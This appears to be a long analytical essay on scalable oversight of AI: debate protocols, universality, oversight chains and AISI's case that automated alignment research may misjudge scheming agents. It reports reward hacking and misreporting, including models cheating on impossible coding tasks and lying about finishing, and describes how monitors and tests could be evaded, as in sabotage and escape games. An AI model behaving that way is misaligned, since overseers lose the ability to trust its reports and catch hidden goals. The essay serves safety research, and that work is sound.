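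He then has to say when one set of beliefs is better than another. Requiring A to be more accurate on every question would be hopeless, because even a badly informed guesser sometimes gets lucky. Instead he asks whom an observer would trust. A's beliefs dominate C's if an observer who heard both would always go with A's. In symbols:

E[X | Φ] = E[A(X) | Φ]

X is any quantity with a limited range, such as one that equals 1 if it rains tomorrow and 0 if it doesn't. A(X) is A's estimate of X, E is the observer's expectation, and Φ is any reasonably simple fact about what A and C believe. Suppose A puts the chance of rain at 70% and C puts it at 40%. If A dominates C, an observer who hears both figures will say 70%. If hearing C's figure would lower the observer's estimate to 65%, the observer thinks C has noticed something that A missed.

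No fixed A can dominate every computation, because there is always a more sophisticated one. Christiano therefore lets A's resources grow with the complexity of C. A family of judging systems is universal if, for every computation C, the member matched to C dominates it. He is mainly interested in systems that need only slightly more resources than C. This is a much stricter standard than whether people could eventually dominate C, and a team that needed a thousand years to do so for an hour of computing would be far from meeting it.

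Christiano acknowledges two awkward features of the definition. It depends on the observer, so a debate judged by Alice can't be universal from the viewpoint of someone who knows a fact that Alice doesn't. It also gives no guarantee, because an observer who accepts that A dominates C has no reason to expect C to trick A, but C still might.

To find out where understanding becomes hard, Christiano considers computations that search many programs for one that answers old questions correctly, then use that program to answer new questions. Suppose the search finds a program that makes deductions from rules, such as "Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying". A can follow the deductions, see that the rules explain the old answers and conclude that the rules are probably true. A can then reach all the program's conclusions itself.

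A program that simulates a room atom by atom is harder. If Alice and Bob are in the room, the simulation contains a lot of information about them, but in the form of atoms. A has to find a way to get from facts about atoms to facts about people. Christiano hopes that this search wouldn't be much harder than the one that found the simulation.

His most difficult example is a program that forecasts whether the stock market will rise. It chooses the table of numbers that maximizes one mathematical quantity while satisfying certain constraints, then reads the forecast from a corner of the table. Each row corresponds to some uncertain fact about the world, but the rows aren't labeled. A can easily learn that the forecasts are good, but to dominate the program, A also has to work out what the rest of the table implies about the world and how far to trust it.

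An understandable argument for why the method works might be much longer than the method, or much harder to find. Christiano expects some good methods to have no such argument. He still hopes that a careful reasoner could find the right reading of the table, because the hypothesis that its rows describe real things would explain both the constraints and the successful forecasts. He rightly calls this discussion "pretty speculative". He worries much more about opaque computations that "just work" than about AIs that design other AIs, because a judge who understood the designer would also understand its reasons for trusting the design.

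This is the strongest case for a comprehension limit, because even a patient tutor couldn't teach the judge what's missing. AI already provides a similar case. The audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose would require AI researchers to show that they deeply understand how they designed a system. But even these audits have to excuse the researchers from explaining the root causes of a model's behavior any better than the rest of the industry can. Those explanations may still come, since the field is young and people are working on them.

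### What an AI has learned

The extended Church–Turing thesis supports the claim that people lack only time, but it can also be used against that claim. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) use the thesis to argue that computing power is probably the wrong thing to worry about, because an AI's advantage is likely to lie more in facts it has learned about the world. If the thesis is true, even a superhuman AI is unlikely to solve the worst cases of NP-hard problems. When an AI seems to solve such a problem, as AlphaFold did in predicting the shapes of proteins, it has probably learned something about the cases that occur in nature. A model of oversight that treats the judge as merely slow could therefore miss much of the problem.

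If an AI only knows more facts than people do, its work isn't beyond human understanding, because people can learn those facts too. The argument for a limit is strongest when the AI's knowledge resembles Christiano's table, which has a good record but no explanation.

Lechner and colleagues' own model adds learning to debate. In each round, the AIs face a new yes-or-no question. One AI proposes an answer, the two exchange arguments, and the judge gives a verdict. The correct answer is the one the first AI could defend against every possible reply. At the start, the AIs know the set of ways the judge might decide, but not which one this judge uses. They see the verdicts but never the correct answers, and each wrong proposal counts as a mistake.

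The number d measures how difficult the problem is. It is the largest number of mistakes that any series of questions can force the two AIs to make if they cooperate, use the best strategy that involves no randomness, and always get correct verdicts. If d is 50, they will make at most 50 mistakes, even over a million rounds.

Now suppose that k of the verdicts are wrong. Lechner and colleagues prove that for any difficulty d, there are problems on which every strategy makes on the order of d·k mistakes. They also give a randomized strategy that makes at most 16·d·k on average. In ordinary learning, where the learner sees the correct answers except for k wrong ones, it makes only about k mistakes plus a smaller term. With a difficulty of 50 in both settings and 1,000 wrong verdicts or answers in a million rounds, debate could produce 50,000 mistakes and ordinary learning about 1,300, ignoring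 constant factors.

A judge who lacks a concept will sometimes rule the wrong way, so the theorem suggests that even a few gaps in understanding could matter. But it describes a worst case, and real problems may be easier. The theorem also applies to any wrong verdict, whether the judge was confused, careless or biased. Even when the verdicts are correct, the model assumes a judge who can recognize a winning argument, which bhauth's boss could not do. The model is therefore better at showing how much harm wrong verdicts do than how often a lack of understanding would cause them.

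Whether the debaters cooperate also matters a great deal. Lechner and colleagues construct an example in which opposing debaters can get half of all the answers wrong, while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake.

### Keeping each gap small

If people turn out not to be universal, Shah would fall back on keeping each judge close in ability to the system it judges. People would oversee an AI only a little more capable than themselves. Once they trusted it, it would help them oversee a slightly stronger one, and so on, so no judge would be as far behind as the boss with the box. A sceptic in the forum discussion suspected that small changes to a model can make parts of it jump to a different way of working, leaving large gaps between steps anyway. Another commenter suggested adding carefully measured noise to a strong model's internal activity to weaken it, which could create as many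 intermediate steps as anyone wanted.

More steps also mean more chances to fail. If each step works 90% of the time, a chain of ten works only 35% of the time. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had language models play four games in which a "Guard" tries to stop a "Houdini" from getting away with something. They rated the players on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player 400 points stronger should score about ten points for every one the opponent scores. They then used the results to estimate how likely a chain of overseers would be to succeed if the final system was 400 points above the first Guard in general ability.

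| Game | The Guard's task | Chance that the whole chain succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | find the secret killer in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | spot hidden sabotage in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | stop an AI from escaping in a simulation | 9.4% |

The chances fall further for stronger systems. These are poor odds for a method meant to keep superhuman AI safe, and even debate fails almost half the time. However, the Guards were language models and the games were simple, so the percentages are weak evidence of how well people would do. Some of the results were also encouraging. In most of the debate tests, more capable judges did better, and more capable debaters were no harder to judge. More capable saboteurs won more often at Backdoor Code, but mainly because more of their sabotage worked, and Engels and colleagues found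 that it was no better hidden.

Shah's team may have better evidence by now. Shah and Farquhar say its work on overseeing stronger systems is mostly experiments with debate, but the team hasn't published the recent ones.

The chain also has to start with people, and the gap there can widen because people come to understand less. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomized experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026), in which developers who used AI while learning a new programming library understood its concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code. They also quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who says that he and his colleagues increasingly depend on the models "even to perceive the world" and that he barely looks at raw code anymore.

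## The view that human judgement errs however long it takes

A judge can have plenty of time, understand every step of a piece of work and still be wrong about it. If people make the same mistakes on the same kinds of question, more time, a better teacher or a second opinion won't help. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at AISI, 2026) argues in detail that oversight will run into this problem under a plan to have AI agents do most of the research needed to make later AI systems safe.

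Under this plan, people and today's agents study the next agent before anyone releases it. They produce an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the new agent isn't scheming (pursuing a hidden goal). If the assessment is good enough, the new agent goes into service and helps assess its successor. Bowkis and colleagues assume that the agents doing the research aren't trying to sabotage it, but they think people could still become confident that a dangerous system is safe.

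### Tasks on which experts go wrong together

Some research tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, are crisp, meaning that success has clear criteria and experts reliably agree on whether the work meets them. Fuzzy tasks have no clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result. Many are still easy to judge. Nobody can write down exactly what makes a photograph show a bus, but people are very good at telling whether it does. Bowkis and colleagues worry about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

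People who hold this view think safety research is full of tasks where human judgement errs however long it takes, because nobody can safely put a possibly dangerous AI where it could do serious harm to see what happens. Researchers have to use substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and then judge how much the results reveal about the system they care about. Even work that looks clear-cut involves such judgements. For example, an agent that searches another model for bad behavior has to decide which behaviors to look for and how to interpret what it sees.

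Their historical example is the ether, the substance that nineteenth-century physicists thought light waves travelled through. Physicists widely accepted it without good evidence, and gave it up only after an experiment by Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's special theory of relativity in 1905. The example is a bit hard on the physicists, since the other waves they knew all needed something to travel through. But it does show that "more time" can mean two different things. Decades of thought by very able people had not removed the error, and it took a surprising experimental result to start removing it. (Einstein's part was largely a feat of thinking, so reflection was hardly useless.)

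Bowkis and colleagues think science has usually corrected itself as people proposed ideas, built on them, found out that some were wrong and revised them. This works well in physics, where ideas are often easy to test, and less well in psychology. A judge who only reflects on a finished piece of work gets none of this correction. For a powerful AI, the result that reveals a mistake might come only after the AI's release, when the mistake could be catastrophic. Similarly, Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research*, is fairly optimistic about evaluating safety research that looks like normal science, but considers "humans think about it" a weak way to evaluate conceptual research.

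### Mistakes that get past reviewers

Human research also contains systematic errors, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that errors in AI-written research will be harder to spot, partly because there will be too much of it to review and partly because people may be unable to follow some of the arguments. They also give reasons that would apply even to a reviewer with enough time and understanding, mainly the effect of training an AI to win approval.

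In a hypothetical example, an AI makes 1,000 errors, of which 900 are obvious and 100 are subtle. Reviewers catch 95% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones. The developers train the AI to avoid whatever the reviewers mark as wrong, which removes each kind of error at the rate reviewers catch it, leaving 45 obvious errors and 90 subtle ones. The work is now much better, but two-thirds of the remaining errors are subtle, and reviewers catch 38% of all errors, down from 86.5%.

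Training did no harm in this example, because the number of errors the reviewers missed also fell, from 135 to about 83. It does harm when the AI can't do a task properly and earns more approval for a convincing wrong answer than for admitting failure, because the AI then learns to produce subtle errors. Yudkowsky made an earlier version of this argument in a passage reproduced in *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*. He writes that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors", which an AI trained on their ratings will also learn.

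Current models sometimes put looking successful ahead of being successful. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 lied about having finished in 29% of attempts. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), mainly blames the way developers grade hard-to-check tasks during training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, finds the problem in a later model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which is very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, though that may not be what the user wanted. But Bowkis and colleagues admit that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch, so these cases are good evidence that the incentive is bad but much weaker evidence that it produces errors nobody can find.

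AI agents may also make mistakes that people wouldn't. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called scheming_test.py, which would reveal the test to the model being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, so a reviewer might not look for it. Models can also recognize who wrote a text from subtle clues, so a model could recognize a test from details that no reviewer would think to check. The file name wouldn't be a permanent blind spot, though, because reviewers could add it to a checklist once someone had noticed it.

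### Ten papers that share an assumption

Even if every piece of research is sound, people can go wrong when they combine the pieces. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new agent isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, they are very reassuring together. But they might all rely on the same theory of how AI models behave.

Suppose the new agent has a 50% chance of being a schemer before anyone studies it. Each of ten papers reports a test that an honest agent always passes and a schemer passes half the time. If the tests are independent, a schemer has a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing all ten. An agent that passes them all then has about a 0.1% chance of being a schemer.

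Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is false, and that if it is false, a schemer passes every test. The probability L that a schemer passes n tests is then

L = 0.1 + 0.9 · (1/2)^n

An agent that has passed all n tests is a schemer with probability L / (1 + L), because the agent was equally likely to be a schemer or honest at the start, and an honest agent always passes.

| Papers reporting a pass | Chance of scheming if the papers are independent | Chance of scheming if they share the doubtful theory |
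|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 35% |
| 3 | 11% | 18% |
| 5 | 3% | 11% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9.2% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 9.1% |

A judge who wrongly treats ten papers as independent will underestimate the danger by a factor of more than 90. More papers of the same kind can never bring the true figure below about 9%, so the judge could read them for years without learning much more. The judge would learn more from one paper that tested the theory itself than from another thousand that relied on it.

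Shared assumptions can be easy to find, as when two papers use the same technique. They are harder to find when they come from agents' shared training data and internal parameters, or from human reviewers' shared biases. Comparing the papers two at a time may not reveal them. Suppose you toss two coins and record how each one lands and whether they match. Knowing one of these three facts doesn't help you guess either of the others, but knowing any two gives you the third. The links between papers can also change suddenly. If the new agent learned to manipulate its own training, every paper that had ruled this out would fail at once.

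One commenter on *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a forum summary of the paper, compares this to the pricing of complex credit investments before the 2008 financial crisis. Analysts estimated how closely the risks were linked using data from a period when house prices had only risen. Each model was reasonable given its data, but the combined position was disastrous. The commenter doubts that better ways of combining the evidence would have helped, because nobody involved had an incentive to question the framing.

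Another commenter thinks people will know that AI-written research contains hidden mistakes and give it less weight, so millions of AI-written papers might change their minds only as much as thousands of human ones. The main harm would then be lost productivity. This is a good objection to the claim that people will become wildly overconfident. In the example above, a judge who allowed for a 10% chance that the theory was false would get the right answer. But someone has to know that the right allowance is 10%, rather than 1% or 40%, and the judge would still be stuck at 9%.

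Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, is more hopeful. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike (2026) concedes that his team made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks in 2025, despite working on them for much of the year. But he thinks researchers could get around the problem by giving agents measurable targets, letting them try many ideas and keep the best, and having them replicate the most interesting results many times. He also says that decisions based on research taste take up only a very small fraction of his field's time.

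Replication is a good way to catch flukes, but replications that all rely on the same false theory only add entries to the table's last column. The time a decision takes also doesn't show how much depends on it. Leike's better argument is that people only need to build and check an automated researcher about as good as they are, whose work they can still read, rather than judge a superintelligence's research. That would avoid much of the difficulty of understanding the work, but experts can be systematically wrong about ordinary human research too.

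### How far experts agree about research

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) provides some evidence on how well experts do at a task of this kind. It describes a test of whether AI models can tell which proposals for AI safety research experienced researchers prefer. Building the test first required finding out whether the researchers agreed with one another.

Baig and colleagues recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, first alone and then after discussing their disagreements in pairs. They also said how confident they were. Baig and colleagues then checked how often a researcher's preference between two proposals for the same question matched the preferences of the other pair, who had not taken part in that discussion.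 Guessing would produce a match half the time.

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Before the discussions, experts agreed barely more often than chance. Talking for longer didn't raise agreement overall, though agreement rose among experts who said they were strongly confident. The 68% figure comes from only 65 comparisons.

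For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals on which a researcher was strongly confident after discussion and had given scores at least two points apart. They also limited how often any proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs. They estimated that other researchers would agree with the chosen answers 77% of the time. Where no second researcher had scored both proposals in a pair, they compared scores from different people. The forum post announcing *TASTE* reports 83% agreement on the 50 pairs that could be compared directly. The best AI model tested, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched the chosen answers 60% of the time when allowed to reason at length and 48% when it reasoned briefly.

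The 77% figure measures how often researchers agree with each other, not how often they judge proposals correctly. If every pair has a right answer and two researchers make independent mistakes at the same rate, 77% agreement means that each is wrong about 13% of the time. But if they share a bias, they will agree on the same wrong answers, and the agreement rate will make them look more accurate than they are. TASTE has no independent record of which proposals were better, so it can't detect this kind of error, which worries Bowkis and colleagues most.

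Baig and colleagues used an AI model to sort the recorded discussions by the cause of disagreement. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, in 9% one did not know about relevant earlier work, and in 6% both found the text confusing. More time or study could plausibly fix most of these. Another 23% came from different expectations, such as how well a technique would work in new settings, which experiments might settle better than reflection. A further 21% came from weighing a proposal's importance, novelty and tractability differently, and some of these may not involve an error.

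A commenter on the forum post also calculated that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, including the discussion, which is too little for a considered opinion. The study shows that experts' quick judgements of research are unreliable, but not whether their judgements would still be unreliable after a week's work.

### Letting a debater overrule the judge

Breaking a hard question into easier ones doesn't necessarily remove systematic error. Bowkis and colleagues point out that some of the smaller questions will still be fuzzy, such as how relevant an experiment on one model is to another. Existing methods assume that a person can answer each of these correctly, and they lack a good way to combine answers whose uncertainties are linked.

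In 2025, AISI proposed a partial remedy for the first problem. It applies to debates between two AIs, and it assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a small fraction of questions, written ε (epsilon), and that nobody knows which ones. Call the AI that defends a claim Alice and the AI that attacks it Bob. Bob may choose a set of questions and replace the judge's answers to them with anything he likes, provided that the set contains no more than a fraction ε of all questions. In symbols, Bob chooses a rule R that equals 1 for the questions he wants to overrule, and it must satisfy

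Pr[R(x) = 1] ≤ ε

where x is a question drawn at random from an agreed distribution, which specifies how likely each question is. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only with an argument that would survive any set of errors of that size.

Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely questions and ε is 1%, so Bob can overrule ten answers. If Alice's whole case depends on the judge's opinion of one experiment, Bob overrules that opinion and wins. If she has 25 separate pieces of support and needs any 15 of them, Bob can remove ten and she still wins. The rule protects against a mistaken judge because Bob can overrule the judge's real errors. But he can also overrule correct answers, so Alice will lose some debates in which she is right.

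Bob's rule has to cover every question that might come up, so he can't write it out in full. AISI proposes saving a copy of Bob before the debate and asking the copy whether to overrule each question. The copy returns to its saved state every time, so it can't change its policy halfway through. The organizers can check that it stays within the limit by asking it about a random sample of questions. But the copy must have worked out a great deal in advance, which could be very hard.

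A more serious difficulty is choosing the distribution of questions on which to measure a judge's error rate. A judge might be wrong on only 1% of the questions people normally face, with nearly all the errors involving a certain kind of statistical evidence. Debaters trained to win could learn to steer their arguments towards that kind of evidence until it made up half the questions the judge saw. The judge could then be wrong on nearly half of them, while still being wrong on only 1% of the questions people normally face. Researchers could instead measure errors on the questions that trained debaters actually ask. They can observe these questions, but they still have to assume how often the judge gets them wrong.

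The rule can also discard too many correct answers. A commenter on the proposal imagined replacing the human judge with a black box that always correctly reports whether a computer program will eventually stop. Alice wants to show that a particular program stops, but can't prove it herself. The answers that bear on her program are a tiny fraction of the answers about all programs. With a billion equally likely programs and ε at 1%, Bob could overrule ten million answers, which is probably more than enough to cover every relevant one. He would then win even though the box is never wrong. The example assumes that Bob can choose which answers to overrule after hearing the question, but it shows why a low overall error rate is of little use when the outcome depends on a few rare questions. Research often depends on such questions, as the theory of the ether did on one experiment's unexpected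 result.

Another commenter asked how anyone could measure ε for questions that have no known answers. AISI replied that in some cases researchers could get more accurate answers from teams with more expertise and more time, then compare the ordinary judge's answers with those. They would also need to know the distribution of questions, which is hard. A fallback is to raise ε until debates stop producing useful work, then lower it a little. This would show the largest allowance for error at which debates are still useful, but not how often the judge is wrong.

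Comparing judges with better-resourced teams is more promising, but it reveals only the errors that the teams don't share. Suppose the ordinary judge is wrong on 8% of questions, and a careful team corrects the errors on 5% but repeats those on the other 3%. The comparison would put ε at 5%, so Bob's allowance would be too small to correct all of the judge's errors. The comparison can therefore give a lower bound on ε, if the team's corrections are right. An upper bound would need other evidence about the errors that even careful experts make.

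## The view that a judge needs little time if two AIs debate

Some researchers think a judge could reach the right verdict on a piece of work without reading most of it or understanding how it fits together. In a debate, one AI defends the work and another attacks it. Each tries to win by finding the other's mistakes, and the judge only has to settle the point they still disagree about. If this works, nobody would need 300 working days to check the new version of Bun. One AI would defend the code, another would pick out the line it thought most clearly wrong, and a person would rule on that line.

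*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes training AI systems by having them debate each other. In its example, two AIs debate where the judge should go on vacation. Alice suggests Alaska, and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped listening early would have missed the passport problem or its solution, so the debate continues until one AI sees no way to change the judge's mind and gives up.

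The AIs never discuss Bali's beaches or Alaska's summers. If there are ten possible statements at each turn, there are ten billion possible ten-turn debates, and the judge hears only one. That debate is informative because both AIs were choosing their best statements. Alice would have used a better objection to Bali if there was one and she was good enough to find it.

Debate offers an answer to the commenter who said that the only good reason for preferring one Go move to another may be that AlphaGo rates it higher. A second copy of AlphaGo plays the best reply it can find, the first copy answers, and they continue until the game ends, when even a novice can count the score. The novice still doesn't know why the move was good, but has seen it hold up against the strongest opponent available.

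Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which the judge was a program that had to recognize a handwritten digit from six pixels of the image. Its accuracy was 59.4% without a debate, and 88.9% when two AIs competed to convince it by choosing which pixels to reveal. The AIs could not lie about a pixel, though, and few facts in human debates are as certain.

### Halving a dispute until one step is left

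The mathematical case for debate relies on a way to narrow a disagreement. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven prime numbers from 1 to 16. (There are six: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13.) Bob disagrees, so Alice has to say how many there are in each half of the range. Her two counts must add up to seven, so at least one must be false. Bob picks a half with a false count, and they repeat the process there.

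| Range in dispute | Alice's count | Her counts for the two halves | Part that Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 4 and 3 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 2 and 1 | 9–12 |
| 9–12 | 2 | 1 and 1 | 9–10 |
| 9–10 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 9 |

Alice is now committed to the claim that 9 is prime. The judge notices that 9 is 3 × 3, and Bob wins. The judge has done four small additions and checked one number. For a range up to about a billion, the judge would need 30 additions and one check. Testing every number at one a second would take more than 30 years.

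The same trick works on any computation that proceeds in steps. Alice states what the computer's memory contains at the end and what it contained halfway through. If her claim about the end is wrong, there must be a mistake in the first half or the second, and Bob says which. Fifty rounds reduce a computation of 2^50 steps, about a quadrillion, to a single step. The judge has to look at the contents of the memory in each round, so the memory can't be too large. This is why the theorem concerns PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

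A judge with polynomial time and no help can answer the questions in P. If one AI may offer an answer for the judge to check, this extends to NP. Each further turn of argument allows harder questions. In symbols, Alice can win a debate about a question q if

∃x₁ ∀x₂ ∃x₃ … H(q, x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = 1

H stands for the judge, and 1 means a verdict for Alice. The formula means that Alice has an opening statement (x₁) such that, whatever Bob replies (x₂), she has a further statement (x₃), and so on until the judge rules for her. Irving and colleagues point out that if the number of turns can grow polynomially with the size of the question, perfect play gives the right answer to every question in PSPACE.

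The theorem is much older than the proposal. Drucker, in *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates*, credits it to work by Chandra and Stockmeyer in 1976. Irving and colleagues added the idea of training AI systems to play the game in front of human judges. They describe the complexity results only as analogies and don't expect real systems to solve everything in PSPACE. Their proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which they leave to experiments. The claim holds in the theorem because both debaters are assumed to have unlimited computing power, so Bob can always find Alice's lie.

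### Why one AI can't just prove its case

For ordinary mathematical problems, debate is unnecessary because a single AI can prove to a judge with little time that its work is right. By the theorem IP = PSPACE, one powerful, untrusted prover can convince a polynomial-time verifier of any true PSPACE claim by answering its questions, with little chance of passing off a false one. By the PCP theorem, the prover can rewrite the proof of any NP claim so that reading just three randomly chosen bits is a useful test of it.

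The proofs of both theorems turn logic into algebra. For example, "x and y" becomes x·y, which gives the right result when x and y are 0 (false) or 1 (true), but also has a value when x is 5 and y is 7. This helps because a formula that is wrong in one place turns into a polynomial that is wrong almost everywhere, so a check at a random point will probably find the error. But someone judging whether a study is flawed can only answer yes or no, and no question we could ask them corresponds to x = 5.

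Complexity theorists study this problem by giving the prover and the verifier a black-box oracle to consult. In *The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False*, Chang, Chor and colleagues (1997) proved that IP = PSPACE fails for almost every oracle. Their proof uses the problem of deciding whether the oracle answers "yes" to an odd number of questions. Changing any one answer changes the correct result. If there are 2^20 questions, about a million, a verifier who consults the oracle 1,000 times will almost certainly miss the changed answer, so the prover can give the same responses as before even though the result is now wrong.

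Two debaters can settle this question by repeated halving, as they did with the primes. Alice says whether the number in each half is odd or even, Bob disputes her answer for one half, and they split that half again. After 20 rounds, the judge consults the oracle once.

Fortnow proved in *The Role of Relativization in Complexity Theory* that the PCP theorem also fails for some oracles, and he argues that the algebra causes these failures. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024) went further in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist*. They showed that no system of short proofs works for every computation that consults a random oracle, even if the prover and verifier can exchange messages and cheating provers have limited computing power.

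Human judgement isn't random, however, and a single AI may be enough when that judgement has the right structure. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, found two such cases. In one, the oracle behaves like a simple polynomial, which is possible for a database but hard to imagine for a person's opinions. In the other, the conclusion would still hold if a small share of the answers were wrong. If it would hold with any 1% of them wrong, a false conclusion requires more than 1% to be wrong, and checking 300 at random would find at least one error about 95% of the time. The full method also has to check that the AI asked the right questions. Chen and colleagues argue that conclusions based on human judgement ought to be this robust anyway, since people make mistakes.

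That seems right for a review of many studies, but some work can't be made robust. Robert Moses needed only a few phrases in a law to gain enormous power. If a draft has 10,000 phrases and one is dangerous, a judge who checks 300 at random has a 3% chance of finding it. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* suggests bringing in an equally skilled opponent, who would read the whole draft and point to the phrase.

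### One human judgement for a million steps

The 2018 theorem is very generous to the debaters. If they disagree about a computation of 2^50 steps, an honest AI may have to run all of them to know who is right. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, set out to limit the honest debater's work as well as the judge's. They treat a person's judgement as an oracle and suppose that someone could check the work in T steps, many of which call for human judgement. The debate has three stages:

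1. Alice writes out all T steps, including her prediction of what a person would say wherever a step calls for human judgement.
2. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge reads that step and whatever it directly depends on, consulting a person at most once. Alice wins if the step is right.

If Alice is honest, every step is correct, so Bob has no error to point to. If her conclusion is false, at least one step doesn't follow from the ones before it, and an honest Bob can find it by doing the computation himself. For a computation of T steps, each honest debater needs on the order of T·log T operations, where the log T factor comes from keeping track of the position in the computation. For a million steps, that is about 20 million operations, ignoring a constant factor. The honest debater wins even if the dishonest one has unlimited computing power.

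With debate, a person makes one judgement instead of as many as a million, however large T becomes. The same is true when an AI invents its own solution and writes a long argument for it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that if a solution could be verified with an enormous amount of human reflection, a constant amount is enough when two AIs compete. If Shlegeris is right that people could eventually check almost any single output, and if the AIs can write out the check, people may not have to spend that time.

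One example is a review of research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. A researcher gives Alice a plan: find the studies, leave out any with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomized trials that measured final exam results after at least six weeks, then do the statistics. Alice carries it out, quoting the text that justifies each decision. She may make hundreds of decisions, but if Bob objects that she wrongly excluded one study, people need only decide whether that study has the flaw she claims.

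People may disagree about that, so the main theorem allows human answers to be random. Alice has to predict the probability that a rater would call the study flawed, say 75%. To draw an answer, she and Bob each independently name a random number between 0 and 1, add the two numbers, and keep only the part after the decimal point. If Alice names 0.7 and Bob names 0.6, the result is 0.3, which is below 0.75, so the review treats the study as flawed. Neither can rig the draw if the other picks at random. Bob can stop the process at any step to dispute Alice's probability, and the judge then polls human raters.

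The "constant" number of consultations is large. As printed, the protocol requires 192·d²·log 100 answers from raters, where d = 150K and K measures how sensitive the final result is to the raters. At K = 1, shifting every rater probability by up to one percentage point shifts the final probability by less than one point. Even then, the judge needs about 20 million answers, and at K = 10 the judge needs about two billion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a version of the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and recommend trusting its somewhat different constants over the printed ones.

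Only part of the 20 million comes from a loose calculation. Alice could shade thousands of probabilities slightly in her favor, and the small lies would add up, so the judge has to measure probabilities very precisely. At K = 1, this means telling 75% from about 75.2%, which would take hundreds of thousands of answers in any survey. The theorem shows that the amount of judging doesn't have to grow with the length of the work, but it can still be far too much.

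People would need to judge debates only during training. The AIs learn from the human verdicts and become better at predicting them. Once the AIs are in use, no person acts as judge, and users rely on Alice's answer unless Bob objects to it.

### How many bits a judge must read

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, study how little of a debate a judge needs to read. They consider yes-or-no questions about an input of n bits. The debaters know the whole input and can make the debate as long as they like. The judge can look up individual bits of the input or of the debate. The debate query complexity of a question is the smallest number of bits the judge can look up and still always reach the right answer when the honest debater plays well.

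Take any question that a circuit can answer. A circuit is a network of simple gates, each of which combines two bits into one. An AND gate, for instance, outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. In a cross-examination, Alice writes down the output of every gate and Bob writes the number of one gate that he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's number, then the output Alice gave for that gate and its two inputs. If it is an AND gate with inputs 1 and 0 and Alice wrote 1, she loses. (Bob can also win by pointing to the last gate if Alice's own answer there contradicts her claim.) Numbering the gates takes log₂(size) bits, so the judge reads

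log₂(size) + 3

bits in all. With eight gates, that is six bits. The table gives the figures for an input of a million bits.

| Gates in the circuit | Time to check every gate at one a second | Bits the judge reads |
|---|---|---|
| 2^20, about a million | 12 days | 23 |
| n² = 10^12 | 31,700 years | 43 |
| n³ = 10^18 | 32 billion years | 63 |
| n^10 = 10^60 | 3 × 10^52 years | 203 |

The result also covers questions that no small circuit is known to answer. For any question in PSPACE, Alice and Bob can first hold a debate of the 2018 kind, which a judge could decide in polynomial time. Alice then writes out the judge's computation gate by gate instead of having the judge do it, and Bob points to one gate. The size in the formula is now that of the judge's circuit, which is polynomial in n even if solving the original problem would take exponential time. The logarithm of a polynomial is at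 most a constant multiple of log n, so the judge needs to read O(log n) bits.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove the converse. A judge who reads at most a·log₂ n bits can look in only about n^a places, because each bit leads to at most two next steps. The debaters can skip every round that the judge would never look at, which leaves a debate of polynomial length. A table of polynomial size can list everything the judge might do. The questions that a judge can settle by reading O(log n) bits are therefore exactly those in PSPACE/poly. The "/poly" means that the solver also gets extra information of polynomial length, which must be the same for all inputs of a given size.

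The number of bits the judge must read also has a lower limit. If every bit of the input can affect the answer, each must be one that the judge might read. A judge who reads 19 bits has at most 524,287 places to look, so an input of a million bits requires reading at least 20. Even a judge who chooses bits at random and errs up to a third of the time must read at least 17.

Some questions come very close to this limit. Suppose each of the million bits records whether one clause of a contract is valid, and the question is whether all the clauses are valid. The debater who says no can use 20 bits to identify an invalid clause, and the judge reads one more bit to check it.

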